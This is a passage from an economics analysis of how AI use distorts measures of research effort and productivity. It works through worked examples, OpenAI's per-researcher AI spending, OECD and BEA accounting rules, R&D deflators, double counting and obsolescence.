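Some of the six answers are better than others as measures of how much research work the laboratory did. If the laboratory minimizes its costs and the way its inputs combine hasn't changed, its true effort grew between 1.98-fold (at new prices) and 10-fold (at old prices).

The laboratory's own purchases can narrow this range. AI became ten times cheaper relative to people, and the laboratory responded by using 100 times as much of it per person. The elasticity of substitution that fits this response is:

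σ = ln(100) ÷ ln(10) = 2

Entering σ = 2 and AI's first-year share of spending, 1/11, in the constant-elasticity function gives:

growth of effort = [(1/11) × 100^(1/2) + 10/11]² = (20/11)² ≈ 3.3

Research productivity then falls to 0.45 of its earlier level. If prices and quantities changed at steady rates during the year, a cost-share index with continuously updated shares also gives 3.3, so using the simple average of the two shares slightly overstates the growth.

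This reasoning fails if AI also became able to do more of the work. Suppose σ is 1, and AI's share of spending rose from 9 to 50 percent because AI could do more. With the old weight, effort grew only 1.5-fold (100^(1/11)), which leaves research productivity almost unchanged. With the new weight, it grew tenfold (100^(1/2)). The average-share index gives the geometric mean of these two answers, 3.9, which is a reasonable compromise but doesn't resolve the disagreement. The laboratory's accounts don't show how much of the extra buying was due to AI's price and how much to its ability.

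### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows how much effort grows under each of three separate changes to the second year: pay falls by a fifth, half of the AI work turns out to be useless, or the price of AI stays at $100.

| Measure of effort | Original case | Pay falls by a fifth | Half the AI work is wasted | AI price stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
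| Wage-deflated spending | 1.82 | 2.05 | 1.82 | 10 |
| All inputs at new prices | 1.98 | 2.22 | 1.96 | 10 |
| Cost-share index, average shares | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Task-equivalents (old prices) | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |
| AI units alone | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

When pay falls to $800, the laboratory has the same people and the same AI work as in the original case. Wage-deflated effort still rises, because the $100,000 spent on AI now equals the pay of 125 researchers instead of 100. The cost-share index also rises, because AI now makes up 56 percent of spending. The rise in the index may be informative, because a laboratory that doesn't hire even though researchers have become cheaper presumably expects little from one more, and the lower weight on people reflects that. But if the laboratory wanted to hire and had no room for new staff, the lower weight would wrongly suggest that another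 researcher would add little.

Waste lowers the task-equivalent count by 45 percent, because AI work makes up ten-elevenths of that count. Wage-deflated spending doesn't change, because useless work costs as much as useful work. The new-price measure hardly changes, provided the analyst notices that the laboratory now pays $20 for each *useful* unit. An analyst who leaves the price at $10 gets 1.49-fold growth and concludes that research productivity was about constant. Growth in the count of AI units falls by half only because the waste is new. If half of the AI work had been useless in both years, the count would still have grown 100-fold.

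If AI's price stays at $100 and the laboratory still buys 10,000 units, it spends $1 million a day on AI, ten times its payroll. Because prices don't change, wage-deflated spending and the two fixed-price measures must give the same result. The gap between 1.82 and 10 in the original case therefore comes entirely from AI getting cheaper relative to people. The cost-share index also matches these three measures, partly by coincidence, because shares of 1/11 and 10/11 average exactly one-half. Headcount and AI units still give different results because each leaves out an input.

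A real laboratory would be more likely to keep its AI budget at $100,000 and buy 1,000 units. Effort then grows 1.82-fold on those three measures and 1.97-fold on the cost-share index.

### OpenAI's spending per researcher

OpenAI has published some of the numbers needed for such a calculation. It reported that in mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organization used more than $600 of AI a day, valued at customer prices. By October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is roughly a fourfold rise in two months, consistent with Emberson's estimate of monthly doubling.

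OpenAI's November report lists agent usage relative to human labor costs among its measures of research inputs. This ratio depends heavily on what a researcher costs. The table calculates it for three assumed levels of pay, so the results are illustrations, not OpenAI's own ratios. The lowest level, $150 an hour, is the rate METR used to value people's work on the speedrun. The last column assumes constant staff numbers and pay.

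| Assumed cost of a researcher | AI use ÷ labor cost, August | AI use ÷ labor cost, October | Growth of wage-deflated spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 a day (about $300,000 a year) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0-fold |
| $2,400 a day (about $600,000 a year) | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.6-fold |
| $4,000 a day (about $1 million a year) | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.4-fold |

At the lowest level of pay, effort per researcher stayed the same from August to October when measured by headcount, doubled when measured by wage-deflated spending, and quadrupled when measured by AI use alone. A cost-share index also shows it doubling if a dollar of AI bought the same amount of work in both months. If a dollar bought twice as much in October, AI work grew eightfold and the index rose 2.8-fold.

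Suppose OpenAI's output of ideas rose by 25 percent in the same period. Its research productivity would then have risen 25 percent if effort is measured by headcount, but fallen 38 percent if it is measured by wage-deflated spending, 56 percent by the higher version of the index, and 69 percent by AI use alone.

All of these figures except headcount and AI use alone would be closer to 1 if they included experimental compute that grew more slowly than agent use. For example, if experiments cost $1,800 a day per researcher in both months, wage-deflated spending at the lowest pay level would grow 1.5-fold instead of 2.0-fold.

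### What a list price measures

The dollar figures are what a customer would have paid for the same use, and OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. If its costs matched Anthropic's 48 cents per dollar of revenue, the median researcher's $2,400 of AI use would have cost about $1,150 to supply, and the October ratio at the lowest level of pay would be about 1.0 instead of 2.0.

A constant markup affects the growth of total effort between two months because it changes how much AI counts relative to people, even though AI use grows fourfold with or without the markup. Halving the value of AI in both months lowers the growth of wage-deflated spending from 2.0-fold to 1.6-fold, and doubling researchers' pay has the same effect. List prices are still the better choice if OpenAI turned customers away to supply its own researchers.

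The list value may also be higher than what the agents are worth to the people using them. The Rundown AI reports on a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A team of ten that gave up four people would save $4,800 a day at METR's rate. If the remaining six each used $2,400 of AI a day, that use would total $14,400 at list prices, three times the savings. The two amounts would match only if a researcher cost $3,600 a day.

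This comparison is rough because the trade was hypothetical and respondents may have been willing to give up more than 40 percent. But a gap in this direction would not be surprising if researchers don't pay for AI out of their teams' budgets. They would then keep using it well past the point where another dollar spent on AI is worth a dollar to them. A laboratory where this happens isn't minimizing costs, so a cost-share index based on its usage would give agents too much weight.

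### The typical researcher and the total

A laboratory's total use of AI is the number of researchers times the *mean*, and OpenAI's headline figures are medians. In August the two were far apart. OpenAI also reported that its 90th-percentile user consumed more than $7,000 of tokens a day. Even if everyone below the median had used nothing, the mean would have been at least:

0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $940

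The true mean was probably well above this minimum. If use followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for quantities with a few very large values, a median of $600 and a 90th percentile of $7,000 would imply a mean of about $3,800. At the lowest level of pay, the August ratio of AI use to labor cost would have been 3.1 instead of 0.5. Fortune (2026) reports that a few users are comfortable running many agents, while most use them more sparingly.

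The median can also grow at a different rate from the total. If ordinary users were catching up with heavy ones between August and October, total use rose less than fourfold. Average running time gives some support for this, since it less than doubled, from 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August to 5.7 per researcher in the figures published in November. The two averages may not cover the same people and tools, though, and an hour of agent time may have become more expensive.

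### No count of ideas

Even a perfect measure of effort would not be enough to calculate OpenAI's research productivity, because OpenAI has not published a count of its ideas. Its November report lists three measures as outputs: lines of code changed, research experiments, and a capabilities index called OpenAI ECI. The first two are closer to effort than to ideas, since a laboratory can double both without discovering anything more. The index is a better proxy for ideas, but it also rises when a company spends more on training.

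OpenAI's interviews with its researchers provide some evidence about where ideas came from. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers also criticized the agents' research judgment. These accounts help establish whether agents contribute ideas at all, but not how many ideas there were or how much each one improved the models.

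Results that are easier to count can change after publication. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A manuscript count made on the day of release would have included the three that were withdrawn.

Output also lags behind effort. Work that agents did in October may not improve a released model until the following year. Because effort is growing this fast, dividing each month's output by the same month's effort would make research productivity look too low.

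## Could national statistics show a change in research productivity that is not real?

Yes, they could show a false rise or a false fall. For a whole country, total factor productivity serves as the measure of idea output, and official statistics on spending and staff serve as the measure of effort. Statisticians set most of the rules for these figures before AI did much research. Under those rules, a boom in spending on AI models can look like a fall in research productivity, and replacing staff with cheap AI can look like a rise, even if research yields ideas as readily as before.

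### What official statistics count as research

National statistical offices take their definition of R&D from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. An activity counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. The definition has hardly changed since earlier editions, which helps keep statistics comparable over long periods.

Surveys based on the manual collect data on money and people separately. They divide money into current costs, such as wages and services, and capital costs, for things the company will use for research in future years. American businesses spent $634.1 billion on R&D in 2021, of which $52.8 billion was capital, according to the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft guide to applying the manual to software. Software accounted for $16.2 billion of that capital, compared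 with $19.6 billion for machinery and equipment.

Personnel figures count only people, in three groups: researchers, who plan and lead projects; technicians, who carry out technical tasks; and other supporting staff. If an AI agent takes over a technician's job, the technician drops out of these figures and the agent's cost enters the spending figures. The OECD sees a clear risk that the two kinds of statistics will move in inconsistent directions as software does more research work.

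The draft's rule for purchased software services can also be applied to AI. If a research project needs the service, its cost counts as R&D. It is a current cost if the laboratory uses up the service, and a capital cost if the service helps build an asset that the company will use only for research. A research team's monthly AI subscription is therefore a current cost, and the company should exclude from R&D the cost of any AI its lawyers and salespeople use. The same rule applies to rented computing, though the OECD cautions statisticians not to assume that charges from cloud platforms are R&D.

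When a company builds its own AI model, only some of the work counts as R&D. Preparing data counts if it is an integral part of the research project and serves no other purpose. Designing and training the model usually counts as experimental development (the D in R&D) at best, even where staff call it research. Maintaining a finished model normally doesn't count. The OECD adds that automation could make much of this work routine, which would raise doubts about whether it is still R&D. If statisticians then excluded it, recorded research effort would fall even though the work continued.

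### Where AI appears in the national accounts

National accounts once treated R&D as an expense but now treat it as investment, along with software. The newest international standard also counts data as investment. Such changes can affect Bloom and colleagues' measure of American research effort, which is based on investment in intellectual property.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles that investment figure. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), a handbook chapter, explains that BEA values R&D and in-house software at what they cost to produce because companies sell little of either on an open market. Software that a company develops to sell copies counts as R&D. Most of what an AI company spends on developing a model for customers probably falls under this rule, including the final training run. Data center buildings and chips are other kinds of investment, and they enter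 the cost of R&D only through depreciation or rent.

AI could easily distort BEA's estimate of investment in in-house software. BEA multiplies the number of programmers by their wage, then halves the result on the assumption that they spend half their time on new or improved software. It estimates other costs from their past relationship with pay and adds them. If a company dismisses programmers because AI now writes the code, estimated investment falls, even if the company produces more software. The estimate may omit the AI's cost until BEA updates the relationship between pay and other costs.

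The third component, entertainment, shows that the total is only a loose measure of research. BEA values new films by the income it expects them to earn, which it estimates from industry revenue. Higher box office revenue therefore raises Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort.

The international standard for all of this is the System of National Accounts, revised in 2025. A draft that the OECD quotes defines AI as a program's ability to recognize, reason, communicate and predict in ways that emulate people. But a definition doesn't give AI a line of its own among the inputs to production. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, written for a conference of the NBER, explain that its value is spread across software, computing equipment and data. They also describe how the revised standard treats the ways in which a company can obtain AI:

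| What the company pays for | Treatment in the national accounts |
|---|---|
| A software license of a year or more, even if the software runs in the cloud | Investment by the company |
| A long contract for dedicated cloud hardware, if the company bears the operating risk | Investment by the company, as a financial lease |
| Pay-per-use access to a model, and ordinary rented computing | Current expense |
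| Software or a model that it builds itself | Investment by the company |

Most businesses that use AI pay for access to systems they don't own. To measure AI's contribution, Bontadini and colleagues propose treating these payments as rent on a stock of AI. Suppose a seed company pays $100 million in wages, earns $20 million from AI systems it owns, and pays $10 million for access to outside models. In the national accounts, its income from AI is 20 percent of wages. Counting the $10 million as rent raises that to 30 percent and lowers the AI supplier's income from capital by $10 million. The two corrections roughly cancel for the economy as a whole, so the error matters more in a study of one industry, where the accounts make AI users look less dependent on AI than they are.

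Payments for AI used in research are a special case because they help create something durable. Bontadini and colleagues would count them as part of the laboratory's own investment. BEA's method adds up the costs of R&D, so in principle it already counts them this way, but only if the company reports its AI bill as a research cost rather than as general spending on computers.

Bontadini and colleagues also built a trial price index for AI from 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. The price of a token from a leading model fell 24.5 percent a year. After dividing the price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the fall was 38.5 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14 to 56 percent. This is much slower than Korinek and McKelvey's 94 percent, partly because Bontadini and colleagues followed the leading models instead of the cheapest adequate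 ones. Dividing by a benchmark score is questionable, because the score has no natural zero and a different scale would give a different rate. For a laboratory that spends a fifth of its budget on AI, wage-deflated spending understates the growth of effort by 0.10 log points a year if AI prices fall 38.5 percent a year, and by 0.57 if they fall 94 percent.

### Official deflators measure different things

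Bloom and colleagues divide spending by a wage, so official price indexes for research don't affect their aggregate series. Many other studies use "real R&D", which is spending divided by such an index. Whether real R&D measures effort or output depends on how statisticians built the index.

An input-cost index tracks the prices of what research uses, such as scientists' time, materials and equipment. Dividing spending by this index gives the quantity of inputs. If statisticians use that quantity to measure research output, they assume that the same inputs always yield the same output, so research productivity never changes. This assumption is a serious flaw in a measure of output, but the quantity of inputs is what an analyst needs to measure effort.

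An output-based index tries to track the price of research results. Copeland and Fixler (2009), in *Measuring the Price of Research and Development Output*, a BEA working paper, start from a model in which an innovation is worth the extra profit its buyer expects from it. They could not observe those profits, so they estimated price growth by dividing the revenue growth of American companies that sell research services by the growth in the quantity of research. They estimated quantity growth by averaging growth in patents and in employees.

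By this method the price of research rose 5.8 percent a year from 1987, while BEA's input-cost index rose 2.8 percent. The industry's real revenue grew 2.6 percent a year when deflated by the output-based index and 5.7 percent when deflated by the input-cost index. Copeland and Fixler suggested using the output-based index for this industry, which made up about a quarter of American R&D, and the input-cost index for the rest. Total real R&D then grew 1.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2004, compared with 2.1 percent if the input-cost index was used for all R&D.

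In an ordinary competitive industry, if a product's price rises 3 percentage points a year faster than the prices of its inputs, the product is becoming harder to make. The same conclusion about research would agree with Bloom and colleagues' result. Copeland and Fixler reject it because inventors can charge more than their costs and can't be sure of succeeding. Half of their quantity index is a count of employees, so the index would miss much of any gain in what each employee discovers.

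BEA later used a different method, described in *Industry-level Output Price Indexes for R&D* (Robbins, Belay and colleagues, 2012). It started with the growth in input costs and subtracted an estimate of researchers' productivity growth. Robbins and colleagues had very little evidence on researchers' productivity, so they used productivity growth in American business as a whole. Input costs rose 2.7 percent a year between 1998 and 2007, while the adjusted index rose 1.2 percent. BEA's 2019 handbook describes this kind of adjusted deflator. Robbins and colleagues also cite a British study that inferred research prices from a model of how industries use knowledge and found that those prices fell 7.5 percent a year.

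The next table applies each of these indexes to research spending that grows 5 percent a year. The indexes cover different years and kinds of research, so part of the difference between their results may be real.

| Price index | Change in price, percent a year | Growth of real R&D, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output-based, US research services, from 1987 | +5.8 | −0.8 |
| Input costs, US business, 1998–2007 | +2.7 | +2.2 |
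| Input costs less general productivity growth, US business, 1998–2007 | +1.2 | +3.8 |
| Inferred from a model, UK, 1981–2005 | −7.5 | +13.5 |

BEA's adjusted figures are meant to measure research output, so using them to measure research effort is circular. The deflator already includes an assumed gain in researchers' productivity of about 1.5 percent a year, so measured effort grows 1.5 points too fast and measured research productivity grows 1.5 points too slowly. AI could make this worse if it raised productivity across the economy, because the adjustment would automatically lower the measured price of research, and measured real R&D would rise even if laboratories did nothing different.

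An unadjusted input-cost index avoids this circularity, but it reflects a fall in AI's price only if it includes that price. According to Bontadini and colleagues, no official deflator yet captures that fall.

### Four changes in the aggregate series

Suppose a country invests $500 billion a year in intellectual property. AI services account for $10 billion of that, and the other $490 billion pays 4.9 million researchers $100,000 each, which is also the average graduate wage. Idea output is constant. The table shows what happens to research productivity if one of four things changes:

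- **Cheaper AI:** The price of AI halves, and laboratories spend the same amount on it.
- **Lower graduate pay:** Average graduate pay falls 5 percent, but researchers' pay doesn't.
- **AI development boom:** AI companies spend another $25 billion on final training runs.
- **Fewer research staff:** AI replaces 5 percent of researchers and does the same work for a tenth of their pay.

| Change | Actual research productivity | Measured by investment ÷ graduate pay | Measured by headcount |
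|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper AI | −1.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Lower graduate pay | 0 | −5.0% | 0 |
| AI development boom | 0 | −4.8% | 0 |
| Fewer research staff | 0 | +4.6% | +5.3% |
| All four | −1.4% | −5.6% | +5.3% |

Cheaper AI makes research productivity look higher than it is when effort is measured by budget or staff numbers. Laboratories get twice as much AI work, which a cost-share index counts as 1.4 percent more effort, but neither measure includes that increase. The error is small because AI is only 2 percent of spending here, and it would grow with that share.

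When graduate pay falls, research productivity looks worse on the spending measure because the same $500 billion appears to pay for 5.3 percent more people. Headcount isn't affected, so if a gap opens between the two series as graduate pay falls, the measured drop in productivity may not be real.

The boom also makes productivity look worse on the spending measure. At $100,000 per researcher, $25 billion spent on final training runs counts as 250,000 more researchers, even though those runs involve little research. If the companies had spent the money on experiments or new staff, much of the rise in effort would have been real, though headcount would miss the part spent on experiments. A bidding war for AI researchers would also make productivity look worse, because the companies would pay more for the same people.

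If laboratories replace some researchers with AI that does all the same work for less money, productivity appears to rise even though research effort hasn't changed. The apparent rise is larger when effort is measured by headcount than by spending, because spending still includes the price of the AI. If laboratories spent their savings on more AI, measured spending would return to its old level, but actual effort would be higher than before.

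When all four changes happen in the same year, one official series shows research productivity falling by more than 5 percent and the other shows it rising by more than 5 percent. The actual change is a fall of 1.4 percent. Averaging the two series would give a figure close to this, but only because of the sizes chosen for this example.

### Spending that comes before results

Research spending enters the accounts when a company makes it, but any effect on productivity comes later. Suppose a country doubles its research effort in year 1 and keeps it there, and idea output doubles in year 4. Measured research productivity halves for three years and then returns to its original level. An observer who saw only years 3 and 4 would conclude that research productivity had doubled. Dividing each year's ideas by the effort of three years earlier would remove both the fall and the rebound, but nobody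 knows the right lag for AI.

The United States may be early in such a sequence. Carollo and colleagues find that investment in data centers has risen sharply, while AI's effects on aggregate productivity appear small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think this mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. A rise in measured research productivity over those years would therefore be weak evidence that AI had made research easier.

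Companies have to redesign jobs and retrain people before they get much from AI, and Bontadini and colleagues note that official statistics don't count this work as investment. While it is under way, the work takes up staff time but adds nothing to measured output, so total factor productivity looks too low. Productivity may look too high later, when the benefits arrive but the investment that produced them was never recorded.

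The latest figures are also provisional. For the most recent year, BEA extrapolates business R&D mainly from the accounts of publicly traded companies. For the first estimate of a new quarter, it relies on a judgment about the trend. If privately held AI companies are increasing research spending faster than other companies, early figures will understate research effort, and research productivity will look higher than it is until BEA revises them.

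### Counting the same research twice

An AI developer's research counts as national R&D. If the developer recovers the cost of that research through its prices, other laboratories pay for it when they buy AI services, and their payments also count as R&D.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on research, and other laboratories pay it $4 billion for AI that they use in theirs. If half of the price covers the cost of running the models and half recovers the developer's research, $2 billion of that research is counted twice. The statistics show $14 billion of effort when only $12 billion of resources went into research. The level of research productivity then looks too low, and its growth looks too low for as long as the double-counted share is rising. (Half is a plausible figure for the first part, judging by Anthropic's costs.)

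This is correct under national accounting standards, which treat a model much like a machine tool. But an analyst measuring effort can avoid the problem by valuing purchased AI at its running cost, if the developer discloses it. Headcount avoids the problem too, because each of the developer's researchers is counted only on the developer's staff.

Outsourcing can produce a simpler kind of double counting, because a company and the contractor it pays to do research may both report the work. The OECD says only the contractor should record it as research performed in-house. It notes that clients tend to overreport, but also that surveys may miss the contractor, in which case the client's error partly offsets the omission.

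### Software work relabeled as research

Nearly 43 percent of American business R&D spending in 2021, about $270 billion, went to software, including software built into other products. Small differences in what companies count as software R&D can therefore change the national total. If companies relabeled enough of their existing work to raise software R&D by 10 percent, reported business R&D would rise 4.3 percent and research productivity would appear to fall by about 4 percent.

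The official line between research and routine software work is hard to apply. The American survey counts work that expands scientific or technological knowledge, but excludes routine debugging, adding functions to existing programs, and writing new software by known methods. Many software teams do all of these in the same week. The OECD cites Amazon, which told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that any dividing line would be imprecise because it researches, develops and maintains its products at the same time. Tax relief for R&D gives companies a reason to interpret the definition broadly, and the OECD warns that the spread of AI could lead more of them to report routine software work as research.

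When a company relabels software work as R&D, the effect on Bloom and colleagues' series depends on the kind of work. The series already counts new in-house software as investment, so relabeling it should only move it from one category to another. But BEA estimates software investment from the number of programmers and R&D from company surveys, so it might count the same work twice. Maintenance of old software doesn't count as investment, so relabeling it as R&D adds to the series' total and makes research productivity look lower.

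Relabeling can affect headcount as well. The OECD recommends that surveys use job titles companies recognize, so that the count of researchers includes software engineers who lead development projects. This would make the count more accurate, but the number of researchers would jump in the year a country changed its questionnaire, and measured productivity would drop.

### More papers per scientist

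Some national comparisons measure research output by counting papers or patents. AI can raise these counts by making documents quicker to write, even as the backlog of experiments needed to test their ideas grows. If the analyst then divides the count by the number of scientists, which leaves out the AI's work, both errors make research productivity look higher than it is.

Document counts and headcounts could grow at different rates long before AI. In Copeland and Fixler's data, patents in the fields that American research companies serve grew 90 percent between 1990 and 2006, while the companies' employment grew 20 percent, so patents per employee rose almost 60 percent. Copeland and Fixler caution that changes in patent law altered the incentive to file during those years, and that some industries patent much more readily than others. A rise in papers per scientist after 2022 calls for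 the same caution.

### Do ideas become harder to find, or go out of date sooner?

Even if statisticians corrected all of these errors, a change in the series could have more than one explanation. Bloom and colleagues read the long decline as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Ando, Bessen and Wang argue in *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) that research has become more effective, but that its results now go out of date sooner because rivals overtake them.

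One study used confidential US Census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, with more than 670,000 yearly observations of factories and other establishments, to estimate how productivity varied with a company's R&D in the previous year. Doubling R&D was associated with about 0.7 percent higher productivity up to 1991, and about 1.3 percent higher from 2008 to 2018. Assuming R&D loses 15 percent of its value each year, the return on an extra dollar of accumulated R&D rose from 8.8 to 23.5 percent a year.

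Such a rise in returns needs explaining, because companies should respond by doing more research until the return only just covers the cost:

return on R&D = price of R&D × (interest rate + obsolescence rate)

The obsolescence rate is the share of its value that past research loses each year. Ando and colleagues were left with it as the explanation for the rise after ruling out the other terms. Real interest rates fell, tax treatment became more generous, and scientists' pay fell slightly relative to other workers'. Ando and colleagues also found no sign that companies had become slower to adjust their research or better able to hold down what they paid for it.

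For more direct evidence, they examined how companies responded to research by others in the same industry. Companies did less R&D after their rivals had done more, and this response more than doubled over the four decades. They used the strength of the response to estimate that the obsolescence rate rose from about 12 percent to about 32 percent a year. They concluded that returns may not have changed much after accounting for obsolescence.

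That conclusion depends on Ando and colleagues holding the assumed obsolescence rate constant over time when they calculate how much returns rose. A higher assumed rate raises the estimated return, because past research then adds up to a smaller stock. With each period's own estimated rate, their figures imply that returns rose from roughly 8 percent to about 50 percent. That increase is more than twice the rise in obsolescence, so something else would have to explain the rest.

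The study also measures a company's output by its revenue. A company that takes customers from a rival gains revenue even if the economy gains little, so part of the rising return could come from larger gains from beating rivals, not better research. Faster replacement of products doesn't obviously slow growth, since customers normally switch to something better. Ando and colleagues argue that research has shifted from developing new products to replacing existing ones, and they cite a separate model in which rising obsolescence lowers growth for a time.

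Obsolescence is a less natural explanation for Bloom and colleagues' results on chips and crops, where output is a physical quantity such as transistors or bushels. Ando and colleagues accept that narrow fields can run out of easy improvements. They mainly challenge the aggregate series and the figures for individual firms.

If the rate at which products become obsolete affects measured research productivity, a change in the aggregate figure after AI arrives would be harder to interpret. The figure might fall because AI helps every company overtake its rivals sooner, even though each project is as effective as before. It might rise because a few companies have pulled so far ahead that their products last longer, even though ideas are no easier to find. Data on individual companies could help distinguish these effects from real changes in research productivity. If ideas were getting harder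 to find, the productivity gain from a company's own research should shrink along with the aggregate figure. If faster obsolescence were the cause, that gain could stay the same or grow, and companies should cut their own research more sharply when rivals expand theirs.
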